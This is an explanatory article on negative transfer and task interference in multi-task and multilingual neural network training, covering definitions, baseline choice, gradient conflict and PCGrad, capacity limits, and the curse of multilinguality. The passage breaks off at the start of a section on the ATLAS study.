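# Negative transfer and task interference as limits on cross-domain generalization

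## What negative transfer means and how it is measured

Negative transfer occurs when a machine-learning model does worse on a task because it was also trained on other tasks. A *task* here is one thing a model is trained or tested to do, with its own data and measure of success, such as translating from Finnish, playing one Atari game, or finding the edges in a photograph. A *domain* is a group of tasks that share a kind of data, such as one language, Atari games, or mathematics.

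Negative transfer bears on whether large AI systems will end up general or specialised. If every added domain improved performance on all the others, the system trained on the most domains would also be the best at each one, and scale would always favour general systems. Where added domains do harm, a *specialist* (a model trained, or trained last, on a single task or domain) may keep an advantage over a *generalist* (a model that handles many domains with one set of weights). That advantage matters little if the generalist's loss disappears in a somewhat larger network, and it also depends a good deal on which two models are compared.

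### How one network learns several tasks

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through arithmetic that depends on adjustable numbers called *weights* or parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training uses a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The training program computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. After many such steps, researchers measure the loss or the error rate on examples not used in training.

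Language models are trained in stages. *Pretraining* fits the weights to a huge, general collection of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Reinforcement learning* scores what the model does instead of giving it correct answers, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In *joint training*, one set of weights learns several tasks at once. Wu, Zhang and Ré, in *When Multi-Task Learning Works*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a shared module processes the input for all tasks, each task has its own small output section, and the loss is the sum of the tasks' losses. Each training step therefore moves the shared weights along a sum of gradients, which need not be the best step for any one task. In *sequential training*, the network finishes one task before it starts the next. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, pointed out that the first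 task then can't benefit from anything learned from the second.

*Transfer* is the effect, good or bad, that training on one task has on performance on another. *Negative transfer* is a result in which performance on a task is worse than a stated baseline. *Interference* is a process in which tasks that share parameters harm one another's learning, for instance because their gradients conflict or because the network lacks the *capacity* to represent them all. Capacity is how much a network can represent at once, usually approximated by its number of parameters. Interference can occur without negative transfer if the other tasks help more than they harm.

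*Dilution* is the loss in performance that comes from training on fewer examples of a task. Suppose a training budget covers 6,000 examples and half of them go to another task. The model now trains on 3,000 examples of the original task, and would do worse on it even if the other 3,000 had no effect on the model. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists a related problem, separately from conflicting gradients: when one task has far more data, it dominates the updates, and the small task gets little training signal.

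*Catastrophic forgetting*, finally, is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network is later trained on something else. It is measured by comparing the model's performance before and after the later training. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison and reports that, after fine-tuning on one task, three small language models generally did worse on a very different task than they had right after pretraining. Such a drop does not show how well the models would have done on the two tasks if trained on both together.

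### From a practical worry to a definition

Caruana's paper was mostly a case for joint training. In one experiment, small networks learned to steer from a single 32-pixel strip of a simulated road image. Training them to predict eight more outputs from the same images, such as the position of the road's centre, cut the steering error by 15.9% compared with the best single-task network. Caruana tried single-task networks of several sizes, so a badly chosen size could not explain the gain. He also shuffled the extra labels at random among the training examples. The advantage then vanished in this and two other test problems, so it had come from the information in the labels and not from a side effect of having more outputs.

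The same paper also contains weak evidence of harm. A robot had to predict what its sensors would register 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead. Joint training lowered the error at 8 metres by 10.9% and raised it at 1 metre by 2.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Caruana conjectured that joint training may help hard tasks at some expense to easy ones, and he advised testing it on each new problem.

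Eight years later, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) studied this harm directly in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*. They collected 3,966 decisions on whether to accept a meeting invitation from 21 people, eight in a military exercise and 13 in an academic setting. They trained a simple probabilistic classifier to predict one person's decisions from 2 to 32 of that person's own examples, with or without another person's data. The classifier allowed the two people's parameters to differ where the data supported it. Data from a similar person improved the predictions, but data from a dissimilar person still made them worse than using no extra data, and this happened for many pairs of people. Both effects shrank as the number of the target person's own examples grew.

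Neither paper gave a formal definition. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied one. Take a learning algorithm $A$, target data $T$ and data $S$ from some other source, and write $R$ for the expected loss on the target task. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R(A(S,T)) > R(A(\varnothing,T)),$$

that is, when the same algorithm does worse with the source data than without it. They call the difference between the two sides the negative transfer gap.

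The comparison must use the same algorithm with and without source data. If one compared the best possible algorithm with source data against the best possible one without, negative transfer could never happen, since an algorithm can always ignore the source. And if one compared a particular algorithm with the best possible one on target data alone, a bad algorithm would count as negative transfer even if it never used the source.

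Wang and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the amount of target data. In one test, a network learned to recognise 31 kinds of object in photographs from an SLR camera, with the help of product pictures from Amazon. With no labels on the camera photographs, the Amazon pictures raised accuracy by 73.7 percentage points. With labels on half of the camera training photographs, they lowered it by 4.6 points. The labels raised the accuracy of the model that used both sources from 76.2% to 84.5%. Transfer still turned negative because the baseline, which did not use the Amazon pictures, improved more.

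### The choice of baseline

For joint training the same idea gives a short formula. With $L_t$ for the loss on task $t$,

$$\text{transfer to } t = L_t(\text{baseline}) - L_t(\text{model also trained on other tasks}).$$

A positive value means that the other tasks helped. The negative transfer gap is the same quantity with its sign reversed. The difficulty is in choosing the baseline, because a joint model differs from a specialist in several ways, and no single specialist can match it in all of them.

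With *equal target data*, the specialist trains on the same examples of $t$ as the joint model and no other data. With *equal parameters*, it is the same size as the joint model, although the joint model has to learn more with that number of parameters. With *equal total compute*, the specialist uses as much compute as the joint model's entire training, but only on $t$, with a larger network or more examples.

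Whether transfer is positive or negative can depend on the joint model's size and the specialist it is compared with. In an invented example, a small specialist trained only on task B has an error rate of 10%. A joint model of the same size, trained on the same B data plus other tasks, has an error rate of 11%. Doubling the joint model's size lowers its error rate to 9%, but a specialist given all the compute of the larger joint model has an error rate of 8%.

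| Joint model | Baseline | Joint error | Baseline error | Transfer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | Small specialist | 11% | 10% | −1 point |
| Double size | Small specialist | 9% | 10% | +1 point |
| Double size | Specialist with equal total compute | 9% | 8% | −1 point |

All three rows are correct. Someone limited to a small network is better off leaving out the other tasks. Someone who already has the large joint model has no reason to switch to the small specialist. Someone with a large budget who cares only about B is better off spending it all on B, though the joint model handles all the other tasks as well as reaching 9% error on B. The middle row is easy to misread because it changes both the network's size and the training mixture. A double-size specialist trained on the same B data might have an error rate of 8.5%, which would mean that the other tasks still hurt performance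 on B at that size and the extra capacity only masks the harm.

In real experiments, too, whether joint training helps or hurts can depend on the baseline. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained small vision networks on about four million indoor images to do up to five tasks, including estimating depth and finding edges. Networks that did four tasks had a total loss 10.69% worse, on average, than four single-task networks that each used as much computation per image as the joint one. The same joint networks did 4.86% better than four single-task networks that each used a quarter as much computation. The first comparison is the one needed to judge whether specialists can be better at their own task. The second is the relevant one for a car's on-board computer, which has to run all the tasks within tens of milliseconds.

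### Telling conflict from dilution

When the training budget is fixed, interference is hard to tell apart from dilution, and separating them takes careful experimental design. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) carried out 751 fine-tuning runs on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For their main experiments, they generated eight types of question from one collection of neuroscience papers. Each of these runs used 6,000 training examples, split equally among some of the types but never including the type being tested.

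Their most useful result comes from a swap on the 32-billion-parameter model, where replacing an average question type with critiques of research methods lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 9.7 percentage points. The swap did not change any other type's share of the examples, so dilution cannot explain the drop. Adding a type, however, displaces examples of the others. Adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points, but that figure includes the effect of losing the displaced examples.

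Transfer was also asymmetric. Replacing an average type of training data with definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, while training on multi-hop questions hurt performance on definitions. A single score for how "related" two tasks are therefore cannot predict which one will benefit. Training on all seven other types in equal parts raised multi-hop accuracy from 20% to only 22%, whereas a mixture without the critiques and two other types raised it to 34%. These figures come from an automatic comparison of each answer with a reference text, which is a rough measure, but the pattern of help and harm was similar across model sizes and in a second model family.

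Even in a clean comparison, joint training may do worse than training on the target task alone only because the tasks were weighted poorly. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the other task's loss by a weight before adding it to the target's. It defines negative transfer as *weak* if the target suffers at some weight and *strong* if it suffers at every weight above zero. In its image experiments, negative transfer was weak for recognising paintings, where a little training on other kinds of picture helped but a lot harmed, and strong for recognising quick doodles. A single joint run that does worse than a model trained only on the target task establishes only weak negative transfer, because it tests just one weight.

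### What an average leaves out

An overall score can also hide harm. Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, therefore separately measure the share of test items that only the specialist gets right and the share that only the joint model gets right. Suppose a specialist answers 70 of 100 items correctly, and the joint model correctly answers 63 of those 70 and 9 of the other 30. The joint model's total of 72 looks like mild positive transfer, but it gets a tenth of the specialist's correct items wrong. Some of these differences are noise, since two specialists trained from different random starting weights would also disagree on some items.

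Current language models show the same mixture of gains and losses. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares two models, one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and the other on several domains. Each model attempted each of the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition 64 times. The multi-domain model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. The net effect was positive, but with 64 attempts per problem, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

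One more thing that a single comparison leaves out is how transfer changes as data accumulates. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, fit a curve to performance at many dataset sizes. With $n_t$ examples of the target task and $n_o$ examples of all other tasks, their model is

$$\text{performance} = c - \exp(b - a_t n_t - a_o n_o).$$

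Here $b$ sets the starting point, $a_t$ and $a_o$ measure how much each target example and each outside example contributes, and $c$ is the ceiling that performance approaches with unlimited data. If $a_o/a_t$ is 0.1, ten outside examples help as much as one target example. This benefit shrinks once the target has plenty of data, as it did in the meeting experiment. A change in $c$ persists however much data the target has, so a specialist with abundant data has a lasting advantage only if the other tasks lower the ceiling.

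## How tasks interfere inside a shared network

Learning other tasks might reduce the best performance a shared network can reach on a given task, because the tasks' gradients conflict or because the network lacks the capacity for all of them. The two causes are connected, though most of the early work was about gradients.

### What a step for one task does to another

Let $\theta$ stand for the shared weights, $L_B$ for the loss on task B, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of tasks A and B. A training step of size $\eta$ for task A alone changes the weights by $-\eta g_A$. If the step is small, its effect on task B is

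$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B).$$

The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. A step for A also lowers B's loss when the dot product is positive, but raises it when the dot product is negative, in which case the gradients *conflict*.

Suppose a network has two weights, with task gradients $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both gradients have length 1, and their dot product is −0.6. With $\eta = 0.1$, a step for A alone lowers A's loss by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.06. Joint training uses the sum of the gradients, $(0.4, 0.8)$, which lowers each loss by 0.04. If each task were trained alone with the same $\eta$, its loss would fall by 0.1, so the conflict reduces each task's progress by 60%.

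Both losses are still falling, and with enough steps the network may reach weights that suit both tasks, so slower progress is not yet negative transfer. But if one task's gradient is much longer than the other's, a step can raise the other task's loss. Suppose B's gradient points the same way as before but is five times as long, $(-3, 4)$. The sum is now $(-2, 4)$, and a step along it lowers B's loss by 2.2 and raises A's by 0.2.

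The formula also leaves out curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along the step. If B's loss curves upward along $g_A$ with a curvature of 10, the step for A adds another $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \times 10 = 0.05$ to B's loss, which then rises by 0.11 instead of 0.06. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argued that conflict does serious harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature. They called the three together the "tragic triad". They also pointed out that conflict alone is no reason to abandon the summed gradient, which is still the correct direction for lowering the total loss.

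### Gradient surgery

Their remedy was PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each training step the program computes every task's gradient separately and checks each pair. If a pair has a negative dot product, the program removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B,$$

and likewise for $g_B'$. It leaves the other pairs alone. With more than two tasks it works through them in random order, and at the end it adds up the altered gradients and takes the step.

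On the two equal-length gradients above, surgery turns $g_A$ into $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $g_B$ into $(0, 0.8)$. Their sum is $(0.64, 1.28)$, which is exactly 1.6 times the plain sum. Surgery has not found a better direction here. It has taken a longer step in the same one, and anyone could do that by raising the step size. With the unequal gradients it does change the direction:

| B's gradient | Method | Step direction | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
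|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Surgery | (0.64, 1.28) | −0.064 | −0.064 |
| (−3, 4) | Plain sum | (−2, 4) | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| (−3, 4) | Surgery | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.064 | −1.6 |

In the last row, A's loss falls instead of rising, though B does somewhat worse. But $(0.64, 4.48)$ also equals $4 g_A + 1.12 g_B$, so a plain weighted sum that counts task A about three and a half times as heavily as task B gives the same direction.

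Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. A single network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in either. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. By these figures, removing the conflict saved data but did not raise the final success rate above that of separate networks. On 20 small image classification tasks, however, a joint network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, against 67.7% for separate networks.

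### Plain sums, tuned properly

Two groups re-examined such results in 2022 and reached much the same conclusion. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several rival methods with simply adding up the task losses with equal weights. When training with the plain sum, they used standard protections against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones), such as penalizing large network weights and stopping training early. None of the special methods consistently beat the plain sum.

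The plain sum also did about as well as PCGrad on Meta-World after Kurin and colleagues stored more past experience for the network to train on, penalised large weights and changed how they put the tasks' rewards on a common scale. PCGrad was slightly ahead on average on the 50 tasks, but not significantly. They attribute joint training's poor results in the original comparison mainly to the lack of a common reward scale. One run on the 50 tasks took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

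Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad always amounts to multiplying each task's gradient by a factor of at least 1 and adding the results, as it did in the worked example. The factors change from step to step and, with three or more tasks, are partly random. Kurin and colleagues suggest that PCGrad, where it helps, does so by making the network fit the training data less closely. With two tasks, for example, it stops at any point where the gradients are exactly opposed, even if the total loss could still go down. On a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, optimisation was not the hard part, since a plain sum with no protection against overfitting quickly brought the training loss close to its minimum and then began to overfit.

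Other training weights can achieve the same result as surgery's factors. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, chosen because the two languages differ so much, and kept the models small to increase interference. They varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying its weight in the sum. Plotting the best loss on French against the best loss on Chinese gives a trade-off curve, along which improving one language worsens the other. Every special method produced a model on that curve rather than beyond it. In most runs, the weights that the methods computed hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved like a fixed weighted sum.

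Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough throughout their experiments, but Xin and colleagues found that the balance mattered, particularly when a network had to label objects and estimate depth in street scenes. There, the labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best models gave labelling less than a fifth of the weight. Kurin and colleagues used the same street scenes but allowed a different stopping point for each measure of success, which may have hidden part of the trade-off. For translation into French and Romanian, where Romanian had only about 600,000 examples, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 were best for both languages at once. The special methods did clearly worse because they settled near equal weights.

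Careless comparison seems to explain much of why earlier papers found such consistent gains. Researchers commonly try only three step sizes, and Xin and colleagues found that shifting those three values caused six to seven times as much variation as rerunning the same settings from different random starting weights. On the celebrity photographs, published error rates ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for the plain sum and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little.

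Computing each task's gradient separately also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues tried using that time for a bigger network instead, making the translation model four times as deep and increasing it from 120 to 187 million parameters. Each step took about as long as with the special methods, and the whole trade-off curve improved for both languages. They did not train single-language specialists at each size, so it is unclear whether the larger models had less interference or were just better at everything. They also tested only supervised learning, in which every example comes with a correct answer.

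### Conflict and accuracy

Even if surgery adds nothing to a well-tuned sum, gradient conflict may still explain which tasks suffer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) looked for this link in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* and mostly did not find it. They took three of the 20 image-classification tasks and trained each with many different sets of other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. During training, they measured the cosine between the target task's gradient and the summed gradient. The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions).

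More conflict was associated with worse optimisation. The target's gradients varied more from example to example, and the network settled at points where small changes to its weights raised the loss sharply. But conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the target task was telling kinds of fish apart, the partner tasks that conflicted most with it gave the best accuracy.

Negative transfer can appear early in training, so it cannot come only from task conflict that stalls the joint network near the end, before it reaches a low training loss. Mueller and colleagues compared joint and single-task networks when both had the same training loss. Their test accuracies separated within a few passes through the data, and the gap often lasted to the end of training. In one case, the target task used half of a set of clothing pictures. Adding the other half as a second task helped,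 but adding it with shuffled labels hurt. Both effects were visible while the training loss was still over a thousand times its final value.

All of this is consistent with the first-order formula, which holds for any loss, including the loss on new examples. But researchers compute gradients on *training* examples, and a step that raises the training loss on a small task can keep the network from overfitting it. The fish task had only about 2,500 examples. With tens of millions of examples, as in Xin and colleagues' translation from English into French and Chinese, there was little overfitting and training loss closely tracked test loss. Gradient conflict may therefore be a better guide to whether tasks should be separated when large models are trained on plentiful data than it was in these experiments, though Mueller and colleagues did not test that. For small tasks at least, a negative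 cosine is poor evidence that two tasks should be kept apart.

### When a network cannot hold everything

Limited capacity is a more definite explanation for lasting harm. Wu, Zhang and Ré analyzed a simple case with a linear shared module and a single output for each task. If the module has at least as many units as there are tasks, each task can have its own unit. Each task then does as well as it would alone, and nothing transfers between them. With fewer units, some tasks have to share, which helps if their data are similar enough and can hurt if they aren't.

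Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, extended this kind of analysis to tasks that differ in how often they occur. They start from a common empirical formula for the loss of a language model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training examples or words:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Unlimited data removes the last term but not the middle one, so a small model should never match a sufficiently large one, however long it trains. They acknowledge that the formula may not hold at such extremes. It also doesn't show which part of the data the small model fails to learn.

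To find that out, they analysed a network that learns many linear tasks through a shared layer of width $N$. Each task depends on a number of *features*, which here are directions in the input that carry information about the correct output. No two tasks share a feature. If task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the training examples, and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, then leaving that feature out adds

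$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

to the average loss. Huang and colleagues call this the feature's *utility*. A layer of width $N$ has room for $N$ features, so the loss is lowest when it holds the $N$ features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that in both tasks the $j$-th feature has strength $1/j^2$. The ranking begins like this:

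| Place | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, 1st | 0.95 / 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, 2nd | 0.95 / 4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, 3rd | 0.95 / 9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, 4th | 0.95 / 16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, 1st | 0.05 / 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, 5th | 0.95 / 25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 or less learns only the common task's features. At width 5, it also learns the rare task's strongest feature, which removes 61% of the rare task's loss if both tasks have a long tail of weaker features. It doesn't learn the rare task's second feature until width 10.

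More data does not help the narrow network, because the ranking depends on the rare task's share of the examples, not their number. The effect therefore differs from dilution. The network has trained on enough examples of the rare task, but its loss is lower when its last unit represents a minor feature of the common task. Raising the rare task's share from 5% to 6% does help, because its first feature then ranks above the common task's fourth and the network learns it at width 4.

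The example also shows what a specialist would gain. A network of width 4 trained on the rare task alone would hold that task's four strongest features and have a remaining loss of 0.22, against 1.64 for the joint network of the same width. At width 10 the figures are about 0.10 and 0.39. The gap shrinks as both networks grow, but in the limit the joint network's loss on the rare task is still about five times the specialist's. Whether this matters depends on whether the difference is noticeable when both losses are very small. The example also favours the specialist because its tasks have no features in common and so cannot help each other, as real tasks often can.

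### The update-and-forget loop

The account so far covers only where training should end up. Huang and colleagues also explain how the small network keeps losing what it learns about a rare task, and their explanation combines capacity and gradient conflict.

When a batch of rare examples reaches the width-4 network, the batch's gradient turns one of the four units part of the way toward the rare task's first feature and away from the common task's fourth. The next batches contain common examples, and their gradients turn the unit back because the common task has just lost part of a feature. By the time more rare examples arrive, little or nothing of the earlier update is left. Over a long run, the unit ends up representing the common task's fourth feature, because that feature has a utility of 0.059 and the rare feature only 0.050.

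A wider network has already learned the features that matter most for the common task, so that task's remaining error is small. Huang and colleagues prove that its gradient must then also be small, at most proportional to the square root of that error. Batches from the common task are just as frequent as before, but they barely disturb the rare feature, which can build up over many rare-task batches.

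They tested this on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. They withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps and then inserted all the missed examples in a single batch, so that its overall share of the training data stayed the same. After each insertion, the narrow networks briefly represented the rare task but lost it before the next insertion. Wide networks kept part of the gain and added to it. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but the narrow ones much more. Since the number of rare examples was equal in all runs, the difference must come from forgetting between insertions.

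### A test in language models

Artificial linear tasks are very different from ordinary text. Huang and colleagues therefore trained versions of OLMo, a family of language models with openly available code and data, at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of normal pretraining text, and inserted two tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain already.

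Both tasks used 100 tokens picked at random, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict one of two label words, depending on whether the first token had the lower value. In the addition task, it had to predict the token whose value was the sum of the other two tokens' values, starting again from 0 after 99. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs were kept for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorising the training pairs. The inserted tasks appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

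Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, on both the training and test pairs. Presenting the examples less often but in larger groups made learning worse, even when the total number of examples was the same. Both results were what the researchers expected from the artificial tasks.

They also compared gradients, which is the most direct test of interference but the hardest to interpret. They computed the direction in which the weights should move to learn the comparison task, then the cosine between that direction and the gradient from all the other text. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text thus moved the same weights as the rare task in the small model but barely moved them in the larger one.

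A cosine of 0.10 is positive, however, and by the first-order formula a positive cosine should lower the rare task's loss. Huang and colleagues count any nonzero cosine as interference, and describe the small model's values as mostly random collisions that vary widely from batch to batch. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a consistently negative cosine would have been stronger evidence. They also measured only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients. And random vectors tend to have smaller cosines in higher dimensions, so width alone would produce some of the difference between the two models. This effect is still compatible with the theory, in which width helps partly by making more room for unrelated updates.

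Huang and colleagues present the OLMo results as supporting evidence, not a full account of why scale helps. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters, or models trained for much longer than usual for their size. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from its normal text, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. In the language models, they varied only how often a task occurred because they had no good way to measure the complexity of natural tasks. Larger models may also learn more from each example or represent things that smaller ones cannot, and both possibilities are consistent with the theory.

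In their experiments on artificial tasks, every network could represent each task by itself, so when a small network failed on a rare task, the cause was the training mixture rather than an inability to represent the task. They note that later training can often teach a small model what it missed. They also suggest that training a model on more examples of a desired task may take fewer resources than making the model larger.

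### Deciding which tasks to train together

An obvious remedy for two tasks that compete inside one network is to train them in separate networks. In *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Crawshaw (2020) treated the study of task relationships as one of the field's three main branches, alongside network design and optimisation, and noted that choosing which tasks to train together is itself a hard problem.

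Standley and colleagues offered an early solution to task interference. Their method divides the tasks among a few networks so that tasks that help each other share a network and tasks that compete do not, while total computation stays within a set limit. But the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of tasks. Five tasks can form only 31 groups, but 20 can form more than a million, which is too many to train a network for each.

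One could use the first-order formula to group tasks by training them all together for a while, recording the dot products between their gradients, and separating the pairs that conflict. Twenty tasks have only 190 pairs. But relying on this alone is risky, because in Mueller and colleagues' results it would have separated the fish task from the partners that helped it most. A grouping chosen for a small model may also be pointless in a large one. In the capacity example, the common and rare tasks compete at width 4 but would barely interfere with each other in a very wide network.

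*Routing networks* separate tasks within one model by sending them through different parts of it. On the same 20 image tasks, Yu and colleagues listed accuracies of 71% for gradient surgery alone, 74.7% for a routing network, and 77.5% for a routing network with surgery applied to the parts that tasks still shared. In this comparison, choosing what to share helped more than altering the gradients.

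For current language models, Siboni and Rostami's swaps of question types offer a way to choose a training mixture by its effect on accuracy instead of by gradients. This requires many training runs, but it directly measures the effect that matters. Because transfer in their experiments was asymmetric, the best mixture depends on the target. A team that wanted the highest accuracy on both definitions and multi-hop questions would probably have to fine-tune two models.

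## The curse of multilinguality

Multilingual training is a convenient way to study how tasks affect one another, because researchers can keep the network and the loss the same and change only the text. The *curse of multilinguality* is a decline in quality on each language when a model of fixed size is trained on more languages. Researchers first described it in 2019 and have since debated how much of it comes from capacity dilution or interference, and how far increasing model size reduces it.

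### A hundred languages in one network

Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, trained one network to translate between English and 102 other languages in both directions. They used 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, with tens of thousands for the rarest languages and almost 2 billion for the most common. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each language and direction, most with about 375 million parameters, close to the joint network's 400 million. They scored the translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one.

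| Direction | Languages | Separate models | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 25 with the most data | 37.61 | 33.85 |
| Into English | 25 with the least data | 21.63 | 26.96 |
| Out of English | 25 with the most data | 29.34 | 28.03 |
| Out of English | 25 with the least data | 11.72 | 12.75 |

Languages with little data gained and languages with a lot of data lost, much as in Wang and colleagues' test with photographs.

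The joint network's figures come from a training mixture that gave rare languages more than their natural share. When the mixture followed the natural amounts of data, the common languages lost less in translation out of English, scoring 28.63, but the rare ones fell to 6.24, about half the score of their separate models. With either mixture, the common languages scored below the 29.34 of their separate models.

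A joint network that translated only into English did better than the two-way network, scoring 36.61 on the common languages and 30.56 on the rare ones. Arivazhagan and colleagues attribute this to the shared output language, since every into-English task trains the network to produce English, while translating into each other language is a separate task. The one-way network also had half as many tasks, so part of its advantage may come from more training on each.

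They then enlarged the two-way network to 1.3 billion parameters. A deeper version matched the separate models on translation out of English, scoring 29.46 on the common languages and 12.52 on the rare ones. A wider version with about the same number of parameters scored only 28.36 and 11.14, so parameter count is a rough guide to capacity at best. The deeper network also had more than three times as many parameters as the separate models it matched.

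Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the effect a few months later in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained *masked language models*, which learn to predict hidden words, on ordinary text in each language. They then fine-tuned the models on English examples from XNLI and tested them in other languages. XNLI is a reasoning test in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

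Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Going beyond 15 lowered accuracy for all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

Widening the network allowed a model trained on 30 languages to match one trained on 7, but a model trained on 100 languages still fell short with an even wider network. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 word pieces regardless of the number of languages. In another test, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces while keeping the total number of parameters constant raised accuracy by 2.8%. Their final model, XLM-R, covered 100 languages with 550 million parameters and did about as well on English tests as RoBERTa, a strong English-only model. They therefore regarded the curse as a limitation mainly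 for people with modest computing budgets.

### Less data or more conflict?

Every model in these XNLI experiments trained for the same number of steps, so a model with 100 languages trained on far fewer examples of each than a model with 7. That difference alone might have caused the drop.

In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding languages hurts a model only because it trains on fewer examples of each. They began with 13 languages and extended the set to 30, 60 and 75. In one series, every model trained for 125,000 steps. In the other, training lasted up to 269,000 steps, so that each model trained on the same number of examples in the original 13 languages. Ordinary shared networks got worse in both series as languages were added, so some of the harm came from interference.

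The amount of harm depends on how much text the language has. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) found this in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* by training more than 10,000 small models on 252 languages. Each multilingual model had one target language, with 1 million to 1 billion tokens of text, plus text from ten other languages. Adding the other languages did not change the amount of target text, which rules out dilution. They also kept the target's vocabulary the same, because earlier work had suggested that the curse might only be a result of vocabularies that split some languages' words badly.

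They reported the effects as amounts of text. For each language, they used monolingual models to fit a curve of performance against the number of training tokens, which let them estimate how many tokens a monolingual model of the same size would need to match a given multilingual one.

For target languages with 1 million tokens of text, adding similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more target text, and adding dissimilar ones as much as up to 22% more. For target languages with 1 billion tokens, adding 1 billion tokens of other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of the target text in the largest models (45 million parameters) and 88% in the smallest. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones when the target language had this much text.

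Chang and colleagues concluded that training on very many languages at once may not be the best choice for any of them. They acknowledged that the problem would be smaller in larger models. But extrapolating from models with 45 million parameters, they expected that a model with enough capacity for tens of well-documented languages would be impractically large.

### Which languages help each other

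*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) tested models up to almost 180 times that size. Its 774 training runs used models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and data from MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages.

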